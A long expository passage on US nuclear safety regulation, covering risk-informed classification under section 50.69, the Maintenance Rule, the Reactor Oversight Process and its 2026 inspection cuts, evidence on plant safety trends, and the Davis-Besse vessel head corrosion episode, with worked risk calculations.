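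Analysts begin with measures of a component's importance in the PRA. These include the share of the CDF from accident paths in which the component fails, and risk achievement worth, the factor by which the CDF would rise if the component were certain to fail. If the CDF is normally 5 in 100,000 but would be 15 in 100,000 if a particular valve were certain to fail, the valve's risk achievement worth is 3. Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, a component is generally a candidate for the safety-significant class if its risk achievement worth is above 2 or its share of the CDF is above 0.5 percent. A panel of plant staff with different expertise then considers defense in depth, safety margins and risks that the PRA leaves out. The 2018 guide says that in such classifications a component is generally treated as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary.

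The relief valve at Three Mile Island would probably have been in RISC-2. It was not safety-related, but the only path to core damage in the previous section's simplified event tree begins with this valve sticking open. The new test also addresses Pigford's objection that engineers had asked only whether the plant needed a component to survive a design-basis accident, because a PRA includes components that can start accidents as well as those that can stop them.

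The rule only partly answers the Kemeny Commission, however. The Commission wanted the NRC to rank components, but the rule sorts them into only two levels of significance, so a component just above the dividing line still costs much more to maintain and replace than one just below it. Owners who don't adopt the rule keep the old classification.

Owners were slow to adopt the rule at first, and the NRC's count of applications starts in 2014, ten years after the rule was issued. According to the NRC, owners had applied to use the rule at 70 reactors by early 2025 and received approval for 63. A year later, the totals were 73 and 67. About 95 reactors operate in the United States, so most now have permission to use the rule.

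An owner with permission can classify its systems and change how it treats the equipment in them. The savings come from RISC-3 equipment. For example, the owner can buy a replacement valve from an ordinary industrial supplier without the full nuclear quality assurance programme, and adjust testing and maintenance within the rule's conditions. For RISC-2 equipment, the owner takes on duties that did not apply under the old label. The number of approvals is weak evidence that attention has shifted to more important equipment, because some approved owners have classified only a few systems. Better evidence would be how many components moved in each direction and how often the RISC-3 equipment failed afterwards.

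### The dispute over voluntary use

Supporters argue that engineers and inspectors have limited time, so paperwork for an unimportant valve takes attention away from an important one. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same argument about compliance. If the PRA ranks equipment correctly, relaxing some requirements can make a plant safer, because staff can spend more time on the equipment most likely to prevent an accident. This benefit depends on whether the company reassigns its engineers to that equipment or employs fewer of them.

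Lochbaum thought the NRC had accepted risk-informed regulation under constant pressure from the industry. He quoted Peter Montague of the Environmental Research Foundation, who wrote in 1991 that risk assessment was an effective way to get permission to expose people to dangerous chemicals. According to Lochbaum, when the NRC learned that a plant did not meet the regulations, it most often decided, based on the calculated risk, that the owner could put off repairs until the next scheduled opportunity.

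A more specific objection is that owners can use the method selectively, asking for relief where the numbers help and keeping the traditional analysis where they don't. The 2018 guide largely permits this. If a request goes beyond established NRC positions, staff may ask for risk information, but the licensee can decline and have the request judged by traditional engineering analysis. The guide also says licensees should look for requirements that need strengthening and propose stricter oversight for important equipment that the rules neglect. But regulatory guides are not binding, and owners have little financial reason to volunteer for extra requirements.

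The backfit rule adds to this imbalance. Suppose an owner asks to drop a precaution, and the change would increase CDF by 5 in a million. The guide allows the NRC to consider the request if the plant's total CDF is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the NRC wants to order a new precaution that would reduce CDF by the same amount. Using the figures from the earlier backfit example, with 30 years left and 2 million person-rem per accident, the benefit is

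5/1,000,000 × 30 × 2,000,000 = 300 person-rem

At $1,000 per person-rem, avoiding 300 person-rem is worth $300,000, so a precaution that costs more would fail the cost test. Even a cheaper one might fail, because the NRC must also show that the safety improvement is substantial. The NRC can therefore accept a small increase in risk even when a reduction of the same size is too small to require. Over many decisions, this difference tends to remove more requirements than it adds.

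A defender can reply that the NRC imposed many requirements before it could estimate their value, so an honest review should remove more than it adds. The backfit rule's exception for adequate protection still applies. Under the guide, staff should ask for risk information if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard connected with a request, and the NRC cannot approve the request without reasonable assurance that the public will be protected.

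The rules also make some kinds of selective use harder. Under section 50.69, a licensee must classify a whole system at once, so it cannot relax the requirements for one part while ignoring an important part beside it. It can still choose which systems to classify. The 2018 guide lets licensees combine changes that increase risk with others that reduce it, but they cannot offset a higher risk from likely events, such as ruptured steam generator tubes, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. These limits prevent some of the worst trade-offs, but licensees still decide when to use the method, which is the main point of the objection.

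The thresholds revive the Kemeny Commission's original concern, because a company can aim to meet a numerical limit much as Metropolitan Edison met the NRC's examination standards. In the diesel example with the common-cause allowance, CDF rises by 1.5 in a million. An analyst could lower the estimated chance that the crew fails to restore power from 0.1 to 0.06, perhaps by counting more on repair workers, and get an increase of 0.9 in a million. Both probabilities might be defensible, but the lower one would keep the request below the CDF boundary.

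The NRC uses blurred boundaries, peer reviews and tests of alternative assumptions to discourage this, and they can work when experienced reviewers examine the request. They help less when a company approves its own changes. In that case, the 2018 guide says licensees should not treat the guidelines as met if the calculated risk exceeds them, which makes the boundary a firm limit. This is sensible because a company should not decide how much leeway it gets, but it also gives the company a precise number to aim for.

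The NRC's current proposals would increase the use of both voluntary and self-approved changes. In July 2026 it published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in response to a May 2025 executive order from President Donald Trump. Plant owners can already make some changes without NRC approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The proposed rule would let them use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this standard. It would also let applicants and licensees propose risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to prescriptive acceptance criteria, which are the specific tests a design or analysis must pass.

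At a public meeting on 5 August, NRC staff explained that these alternatives would be easier to request than an exemption because the owner would not have to show special circumstances. They would be harder to justify on safety grounds, because an exemption requires only that the change pose no undue risk, while an alternative would have to provide the same level of safety as the existing requirement. That test is stricter than the one in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which permits small increases in risk, and it would limit how far owners could use the alternatives to lower safety. It would not require owners to use the method where it might reveal a need for more protection. The NRC plans to publish the final rule in December 2026.

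## Rules that set results: the Maintenance Rule and the Reactor Oversight Process

The Maintenance Rule, section 50.65 of the NRC's rules, is mandatory for every operating reactor, whereas section 50.69 and Regulatory Guide 1.174 are optional. The commissioners issued the rule in July 1991 and gave plant owners until July 1996 to prepare. NRC's *Reports and guidance documents; availability, etc*, a notice about the first inspections, describes it as the agency's first risk-informed, performance-based regulation.

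NRC teams had inspected maintenance at the plants before the commissioners adopted the Maintenance Rule. Petrone, Correia and Black's *Lessons Learned from Early Implementation of The Maintenance Rule* reports that the teams found adequate programmes, but also equipment that kept failing because nobody had identified the root cause. Owners often did not track how equipment performed over time or consider the risk to the plant when they scheduled work. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Requires Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance Programs* (1991) presented the rule as a way to minimize failures caused by ineffective maintenance. The rule left the methods to the owners and, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* points out, required no new maintenance techniques.

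### Which equipment the rule covers

The rule covers all safety-related equipment. According to NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), it also covers other equipment in three situations:

- The plant relies on the equipment to limit an accident, or operators use it in emergency procedures.
- Its failure could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job.
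- Its failure could set off a safety system or cause a scram, which is a rapid shutdown of the reactor.

The relief valve at Three Mile Island would fall under the last of these, because emergency injection started after the valve stuck open. The feedwater equipment whose failure began the accident would too.

Between September 1994 and March 1995, NRC staff visited nine sites whose owners had volunteered to apply the rule early. The owners had put between 37 and 69 percent of each plant's systems and structures under the rule. They had included most of the safety-related equipment, but the NRC team thought the owners of seven sites had wrongly left out other items. Four sites had missed one item each, and one had missed fifteen.

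One owner had left out the circulating water system, which cools the steam leaving the turbine. If it fails, the turbine can stop and the reactor can then scram. The owner argued that the system had never failed badly enough to cause this, that it had four separate trains of pumps and pipes, and that operators would have time to act. It also argued that the system would cause a scram only indirectly, and that its failure was hypothetical. The team rejected all these arguments. Under the rule, an owner has to assume the equipment fails and ask whether a scram could follow.

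Another owner had excluded its electrical grounding system because it had caused no significant problems, in effect reading "could cause" as "has caused". A third had excluded the control room alarms, reasoning that gauges and chart recorders gave the same information, but its operators told the team that the alarms often gave the first warning of a problem.

These are arguments about a regulation's wording, the kind of work the Kemeny Commission thought took too much of engineers' time. A performance-based rule does not get rid of such arguments, because someone still has to decide what the rule covers, and a narrow reading still saves the owner money.

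### Moving equipment between two lists

Under paragraph (a)(1) of the rule, owners must set goals for their equipment, monitor it against those goals and take corrective action when it misses them. Paragraph (a)(2) exempts equipment from this monitoring if the owner has demonstrated that preventive maintenance keeps it working. Read literally, the rule makes monitoring against goals the default. The industry's guide to the rule, which the NRC endorsed in 1993, reverses that default. Owners first put most equipment on the (a)(2) list and measure it against performance criteria. They move an item to the (a)(1) list if it does not meet its criteria or repeatedly fails in ways that better maintenance could have prevented.

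An owner might allow a backup feedwater pump one preventable failure in two years and 100 hours a year out of service (the figures are invented). If the pump fails in March because a mechanic fitted a seal badly, and again in October for the same reason, it moves to the (a)(1) list. The engineer responsible for the pump looks for the cause, corrects it and sets a goal, such as twelve monthly tests without a failure. Once the pump meets the goal, it can return to the (a)(2) list. The NRC doesn't set these numbers, but it can cite an owner for leaving equipment on the (a)(2) list after maintenance has proved ineffective.

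The team found a real example at one site, where a turbine-driven backup feedwater pump had shut itself down for running too fast. Mechanics blamed a faulty logic card and replaced it. Three months later the pump shut down the same way twice more, and they replaced another card and found a faulty seal. Two months after that it shut down a fourth time, and they blamed the card again. The team concluded that a more thorough investigation of the first failure might have prevented the others, and the owner began sending all proposed corrective actions to a panel of experts. An owner could let such failures recur for years and still satisfy a prescriptive rule that required regular tests and prompt repairs. Under the Maintenance Rule, repeated failures are evidence that the maintenance is not working.

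However, Petrone and colleagues reported that some owners were reluctant to use the (a)(1) list, because a long list might suggest to the NRC or to their own managers that maintenance was poor. The nine sites had only 29 of their 874 items on it, with between one and six at each site. The team promised that the NRC would not treat a long list as a sign of poor maintenance or use the list to grade a plant's maintenance. It also warned managers not to judge their staff by the list's length. This was sensible, since the rule depends on engineers being willing to list failing equipment. But it also means that outsiders cannot compare plants by the length of the list, the most obvious number the rule produces.

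Petrone and colleagues considered results-based rules harder to enforce because it may be less clear what compliance requires. The NRC left details out of this rule, but owners learned much of what compliance required from the guide written by the industry's trade group. While writing it, the group asked to see the NRC's draft inspection procedure so that it would know what inspectors expected. All nine volunteers followed the guide, though one took major exceptions.

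### Risk while equipment is out of service

Maintenance makes equipment more reliable, but equipment often has to be taken out of service for it. Suppose a pump fails to start 2 percent of the time and is out for maintenance 1 percent of the time. It will be unavailable in about 3 percent of emergencies. If doubling the maintenance cuts the failures only to 1.5 percent, the pump will be unavailable in about 3.5 percent, so the extra work will have made the plant less safe. Paragraph (a)(3) requires owners to review this balance at least once every refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between reviews.

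The danger is greater when two jobs overlap. Take a plant with a CDF of 5 in 100,000 per year, which rises to 2 in 10,000 while one backup pump is out of service. A three-day repair adds a core damage probability of

(0.0002 − 0.00005) × 3/365 = 0.0000012

or 1.2 in a million. Now suppose that electricians disconnect the other pump's power supply during the same three days, and that the CDF rises to 5 in 1,000 while both pumps are unavailable. The added probability is

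(0.005 − 0.00005) × 3/365 = 0.000041

or 41 in a million. If they waited until the first pump was back, and their job carried the same risk as the first repair, the two jobs together would add only about 2.5 in a million. The work is identical, and the overlap alone makes it 16 times as dangerous. (These figures are also invented.)

The 1991 rule said only that owners should consider such effects. By July 1998 the NRC had inspected every site. All the owners had programmes for assessing them, but inspectors found cases where plant staff had not done the assessments, including some that significantly increased risk. The NRC's staff had recommended a change in August 1997, and the commissioners had approved work on a binding requirement that December (NRC 1998). They adopted it in July 1999 as paragraph (a)(4), which requires owners to "assess and manage" the added risk before any maintenance,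 including while the reactor is shut down. Owners use charts of permitted combinations or software that recalculates the risk as equipment goes in and out of service. According to a paper that Julka co-wrote, all American plants had added the risk of fire to these assessments by December 2013.

NRC (1997) called the rule's implementation, inspection and enforcement successful after the first 18 inspections. *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* (Wong, Talbot and colleagues, 1999) was also mostly favourable after 68 inspections. But the early inspections had found that some owners set criteria that departed from the reliability and availability figures in their own risk assessments without adequate technical justification. If an assessment assumes that a pump is out of service 1 percent of the time and the owner's criterion allows 4 percent, the plant can meet the criterion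 while running at a higher risk than the owner has calculated. Both reviews also covered mainly whether owners had set up what the rule required, so they are weaker evidence on whether equipment failed less often as a result.

### From grades to colours

The maintenance grade that worried owners came from the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, the NRC's earlier system for grading plants. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper for the commissioners, says that people viewed the assessments as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. The staff proposed a more objective system in January 1999, and the Reactor Oversight Process replaced the grades in April 2000.

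The new process divides a plant's work into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that challenge the safety systems, keeping those systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover radiation doses to workers and to the public, and the last covers security. The NRC judges each cornerstone by performance indicators, which are statistics from the plant, and by baseline inspections that it carries out at every plant. It rates each indicator and inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness.

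One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 "critical" hours, meaning hours when the chain reaction is running. That is about 80 percent of a year. The calculation is

rate = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 / critical hours

Suppose the indicator turns white above a rate of 3 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours. If a reactor has three shutdowns in 8,000 critical hours, its rate is 2.6 and the indicator stays green, but three in 6,000 hours gives a rate of 3.5, which turns it white.

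A threshold like this detects only large differences between plants. Suppose shutdowns happen at random and an ordinary plant averages one per 7,000 critical hours. A plant with twice that rate would have more than three in only about one 7,000-hour period in seven. A green result is fairly good evidence that a plant is not in serious trouble, but weak evidence that it is as well run as other plants.

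Inspection findings go through the significance determination process. For a finding about equipment, analysts estimate how much the problem increased the risk of core damage while it lasted. Suppose an inspector at the plant in the earlier example finds that someone has left a valve closed, disabling one backup pump. If the valve was closed for 20 days, the increase is

(0.0002 − 0.00005) × 20/365 = 0.0000082

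or 8.2 in a million. If the colours followed the boundaries in Regulatory Guide 1.174, with green below 1 in a million and white from there to 1 in 100,000, the finding would be white.

But perhaps nobody recorded when the valve was closed. The NRC might assume it had been closed since the last successful test, 20 days before the inspection, while the owner argues that a worker closed it only two days before. If the owner is right, the increase is 0.82 in a million and the finding is green. They could also dispute whether operators would have noticed and reopened the valve in time. The colours make the NRC's reasoning easier to check than a grade did, but they also give an owner specific assumptions to contest.

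Owners have a reason to contest the colours because the NRC uses them in its action matrix to decide how to respond. As findings and indicators worse than green accumulate, a plant moves into higher columns of the matrix, and the NRC adds supplemental inspections to the baseline programme. An owner still has to correct a green finding, but the finding does not move the plant to another column.

### A system that is nearly always green

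The NRC's figures show a large improvement since 2000. Accident precursors, events or equipment faults that the agency judges brought a plant closer to core damage, have fallen by about 60 percent. The average number of scrams a year since 2020 is roughly half what it was in the first five years of the process. The yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014, and the number of indicators worse than green has been 86 percent lower. Reactor closures explain little of this, because the trends are essentially the same per operating reactor.

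The indicators have become less useful. From 2015 to 2024, every indicator that left green involved a sudden disturbance to the plant, of a kind that inspectors already follow up individually. The indicators for matters such as emergency preparedness and radiation doses stayed green at every plant for all ten years, so the NRC could not use them to distinguish one plant from another.

The fall in serious findings is also weaker evidence of good management than it seems. NRC staff attribute much of it to modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous, and some of it to revised thresholds for security. If an owner installs a third source of feedwater, leaving a valve closed adds less to the risk, and a mistake that would once have been rated white may now be rated green. The lower rating correctly reflects the smaller danger to the public, but it does not show that workers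 have become less likely to leave valves closed.

Some of the subjectivity in the old grades survived at the lower end of the new scale, where green findings depend heavily on the inspectors. Before rating a problem, an inspector must decide whether it is "more than minor" and belongs in the public report. NRC regions applied this test differently, which produced a gap between them in the number of green findings. The gap peaked in 2013, and the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. Over the next five years, the number of green findings identified by inspectors fell much more steeply than the number revealed when something went wrong at the plant.

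An indicator can also change the behaviour it measures. If a plant's colour depends on the number of shutdowns, operators may hesitate to order one. NRC inspectors who verified the indicators found very few violations. Most involved the checking and reporting of data, and very few changed a plant's place in the action matrix. These findings are evidence against widespread misreporting, but the checks would not detect a crew that delayed shutting down a troubled reactor to keep the count low.

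The process deals with management and culture mostly through problem identification and resolution, the NRC's term for how well a company finds and fixes its own faults. The inspection procedure for this area also has inspectors monitor whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns, and a regional administrator can approve a closer inspection if they don't. Over ten years the procedure produced 972 findings, more than any other, but only 12 were white. Culture is a poor fit for a scale based on core damage because risk assessments leave out its effect on how crews behave.

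### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight, and Trump's May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC staff first planned to develop better indicators that covered more of each cornerstone, and then to reduce the inspections these made unnecessary. Industry representatives replied that the NRC already had access to the data it needed. The staff dropped the wholesale revision of the indicators and went directly to reducing inspections.

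In July 2025 inspectors began checking the minimum number of items each procedure allowed instead of the usual average. In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger changes which, together with the reductions already made, would cut inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
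| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The plan ends the separate inspection of maintenance effectiveness and moves parts of it into two other inspections. According to the inspection procedure NRC staff used, that inspection was meant to supplement the indicators with independent oversight, including oversight of how owners applied the Maintenance Rule and dealt with common-cause failures. The plan also ends the separate inspection to verify the indicators and moves parts of that work to other procedures.

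On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the plan with changes. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection of problem identification and resolution, which took place every two years and had found none of the 12 white findings. The commissioners kept it but made it smaller and narrower and scheduled it every three years. They also decided that a new 175-hour engineering inspection should take place every three years instead of annually, which averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old programme. The NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, still gives the total cut as 38 percent. The change to engineering inspections alone would raise that to about 44 percent, before adding back the hours for the inspection that the commissioners kept.

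The NRC also raised the threshold for a "more than minor" finding. For most problems, inspectors will now need to show an actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not have worked. A fault that might cause a disturbance later, or that reduces a safety margin without disabling the equipment, will count as minor. Owners must still correct it, but it will not appear as a finding in a public report. The staff hope this will make inspectors more consistent, which is plausible because inspectors can more easily agree that a pump was unavailable than that it might have become so. But the public record will contain fewer early warnings. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant was running normally while operators ignored a procedure about a hot pipe, a sign of a leak. Under the new test, that might count as minor, depending on how an inspector judged the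 leak.

The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden design problems and taking longer to notice early signs of decline. Fewer green findings may also make it harder to spot "cross-cutting" issues, which are weaknesses that affect several parts of a plant's work. The official who signed for Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, refused to concur with the paper. The agency has not published the formal objection it received to the new screening test.

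NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program" (NRC, 2026). The argument for them is that plants have improved greatly while inspection hours have hardly changed, and that some inspections take a lot of time and find almost nothing. Because the baseline programme shrank by only about 7 percent between 2000 and 2025, the record shows how plants perform under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year and provides little evidence about how they would perform under 1,245. An inspection that finds nothing may be unnecessary, or the owner may have prepared carefully because inspectors were coming. The NRC could have tested these explanations by making the cuts at some plants first and comparing them with the rest.

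Security oversight is changing in the same direction. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants. The owners will lead the drills and the NRC will observe.

The staff are due to assess the results by December 2028, and the commissioners said the NRC could readjust the inspections if safety performance declined significantly. The staff will struggle to detect a decline from green findings, because the higher threshold will reduce their number whatever happens at the plants. They will have to rely more on shutdowns, accident precursors and serious findings, which tend to appear after a problem has developed. Rebuilding the programme would also require inspectors. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight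 Process* (2026) notes that the commissioners told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's resources shift away from oversight.

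## How well risk-informed regulation has worked

The argument for the NRC's 2026 inspection cuts depends on how much the plants have improved. American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1979, but most of the improvement came before the main risk-informed rules took effect, and several other things changed at the plants in the same years.

### The record before and after 2000

The longest consistent series is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. The American average was about 56 percent in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. It has since levelled off at a little over 90 percent, so almost nine-tenths of the gain came before 2000. The capacity factor measures output, which a company can raise by putting off repairs, but a plant whose equipment keeps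 failing is unlikely to sustain high output over many years.

More direct measures showed a similar trend. Automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. What the NRC calls "significant events", such as the loss of an important safety system, fell from close to one per reactor per year at the end of the 1980s to below 0.1 by 2000. Owners' estimates of core damage frequency (CDF) fell severalfold between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, but this is weaker evidence because the fall partly reflects revised calculations, like those that brought the estimate for Watts Bar closer to its sister plant's, as well as new equipment and procedures.

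The Maintenance Rule, Regulatory Guide 1.174 and the Reactor Oversight Process all came into use between 1996 and 2000, so none of them can explain the improvement in plant safety during the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC itself said it could adopt a risk-informed approach because more than 25 years of operating experience had already made the plants safer.

Studies using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) had been exposing weaknesses in particular plants since the 1970s. PRA may therefore have contributed to the early improvement, before the NRC used it to relax requirements or decide where to inspect.

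The safety record kept improving after 2000, with fewer accident precursors and unplanned shutdowns, though from a much better starting point. For each precursor, NRC analysts estimate how likely the event or fault was to lead to core damage. They have put none above 1 in 1,000 since 2002. The highest estimate since then, about 8 in 10,000, was for a 2020 windstorm that cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. This record is good evidence that the new system did not cause a general decline in safety, but it does not establish that the system caused the improvement.

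### Other explanations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been evaluating plants since 1980, so the timing of its peer reviews fits the record better than that of the risk-informed rules. But the TMI Action Plan, better training and the workforce's growing experience with large reactors came in the same years. INPO evaluated every plant, so there is no group of American reactors without peer review to compare with the others.

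Closures also raised the average. Owners permanently shut about a dozen reactors between 1989 and 1998, several of them poor performers. Suppose a country has 110 reactors, ten of which average four unplanned shutdowns a year while the rest average one. The overall average is

(10 × 4 + 100 × 1) / 110 = 1.27

If the owners close the ten worst, the average falls to 1 even though no plant has improved. Counting events per reactor does not remove this effect. The effect continued after 2000, when the closures included Fort Calhoun in Nebraska and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, which had both needed heightened NRC oversight. But closing a tenth of the plants could not by itself have cut the average number of shutdowns from seven to one.

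Ownership is the only explanation that researchers have been able to test with a comparison group. When states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, whose income depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period.

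For example, suppose that unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the rest. (These figures are invented.) The estimated effect of the sale is

(0.6 − 1.0) − (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.2

Hausman found that safety improved across various measures after the transfers and that generation increased. Her shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), says more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. The likely reason for any improvement is that a plant selling power at market prices earns nothing while it is shut down, so its managers have an incentive to avoid safety incidents.

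The design assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. If buyers mostly chose plants that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too favourable. The incentive may also weaken at a plant nearing permanent closure. In the version published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), Hausman noted that the plants were ageing and that some might face long-term profitability problems.

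The comparison cannot measure the effect of the NRC's rules, because subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally. The effect of the optional rules would be easier to measure. Owners adopted section 50.69 at different times, so a researcher could compare equipment failures at plants that had reclassified their equipment with failures at plants that had not yet reclassified theirs.

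Fines and violations are a poor substitute for such a study. The Nation reports that after the 1994 elections, Republicans in Congress tried to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and that the agency's fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. According to the article, political pressure led to a loss of serious oversight. Measures of plant performance kept improving in those years, which is evidence against a collapse in safety. But none of those measures detected the acid that was eating through the top of a reactor in Ohio during the same period.

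### Cracked nozzles and a bulletin

The reactor was at Davis-Besse, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The new problem was in the vessel head, an 80-ton steel cap bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the equipment that moves the control rods. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists rust but can crack under stress in hot water.

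A crack that runs along a nozzle lets water leak out. A crack that runs around it is more dangerous, because the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle and leave a hole a few inches wide. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. If the leaking water flashes to steam, it leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but if it stays liquid, the acid can quickly dissolve carbon steel.

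Engineers knew about both hazards. The first known crack in such a nozzle had appeared at a French reactor in 1991, and tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year. In 1993 the industry concluded that routine inspections would find a leak well before it seriously damaged a vessel head, and the NRC agreed. The NRC encouraged companies to develop better ways of detecting small leaks but did not require them, and the companies did not install any. French regulators ordered extensive examinations of the nozzles, and plant operators found it cheaper to replace the heads.

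In spring 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. That August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. The NRC identified 12 reactors that already had cracks or were highly likely to have them, and the owners of ten planned to inspect in time. The eleventh, a reactor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, received an extension to mid-January because it had been shut down for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy, which owned the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to run it until its refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002.

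### The decision to wait

NRC staff had good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. The NRC drafted an order that would have shut the plant by the end of December.

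The NRC had no guidance written for such a decision, so its staff used the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which was meant for requests to change a licence. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them. Defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring were inadequate because the required inspections could not reveal every crack, and the estimated risk was close to unacceptable and very uncertain.

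At the end of November, NRC officials told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted within days. One official later called the measures "window dressing", because a seven-degree drop over seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but later learned that FirstEnergy had meant to add the task to someone's ordinary duties.

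The risk estimate combined two numbers. The NRC put the frequency of a nozzle failure that would cause a loss of coolant at 0.02 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027. Together they give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054

or 5.4 in 100,000 per year. The delay lasted about seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year, and the NRC put the added probability of core damage over that time at about 5 in a million. (The multiplication actually gives 7.)

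GAO compared the yearly figure with the limit in Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase of 10 in a million, and concluded that the NRC had exceeded the level of risk it generally accepted. In its reply to a draft of the audit, the NRC called this factually incorrect (NRC 2004). It argued that the yearly figure was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed to run the plant for a year. Averaged over a full year, the seven weeks added 5 in a million to the core damage frequency, which the guide allowed.

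The NRC was right that a danger lasting seven weeks is less likely to cause an accident than the same danger lasting a year, but averaging can make a high risk look acceptable if it is brief. GAO cited a separate NRC guideline for temporary changes that suggested a limit of 5 in 10 million, a tenth of the agency's estimate. The NRC replied that this limit applied only to decisions about how long equipment could be out of service. Neither guideline had been written for a reactor suspected of leaking, so each side could choose a threshold that supported its conclusion.

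### What the estimate left out

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on 16 February and found cracks in several nozzles, as the NRC's staff had predicted. In early March, one of the repaired nozzles tipped sideways as workers were withdrawing a machine from it. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes the cavity they found beside it, which covered 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way through the steel.

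Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick had been holding back the reactor's water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the core would have depended on the emergency cooling systems. In May 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. If the lower figure was right, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until 31 March would have used up most of that time.

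The NRC's estimate had covered only a nozzle breaking off, so it assigned no risk to acid eating through the head. In September 2004 its analysts calculated that the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown had been about 6 in 1,000. They included two other faults at the plant: debris could have blocked the recirculation of emergency cooling water, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have failed. Spread evenly over the year, their figure gives

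0.006 × 0.13 = 0.00078

for seven weeks, or about 150 times the estimate the NRC had used. The two studies did not cover the same faults, so the ratio is only a rough guide. An even spread probably understates the last weeks, when the cavity was at its largest.

GAO's three consultants, including former Kemeny Commission member Thomas Pigford, concluded that the NRC should have anticipated corrosion and that analyzing the uncertainty would probably have shown the estimate to be of little use. If the estimate was off by even a factor of ten either way, the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 in 10 million, which the guide treats as very small, to 5 in 100,000, far above its limit.

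The NRC replied that the other plants' leaks had left only small amounts of dry crystals and had not corroded the heads. It had also understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the head during earlier shutdowns. This makes the omission easier to understand, but the NRC had recognized in an internal memo in December 1994 that leaking water could corrode the head. It had set the danger aside because some analyses suggested that serious damage would take at least six to nine years.

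### Four years of warnings

The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so the seven-week delay was only the last part of a much longer failure. The reactor's unexplained leakage had been 0.06 gallons a minute or less until 1998, when it rose to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy traced most of the increase to a faulty relief valve and repaired it in 1999, but leakage afterwards was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the old level. This was below the licence limit of 1 gallon a minute, and inspectors did not pursue the remaining increase.

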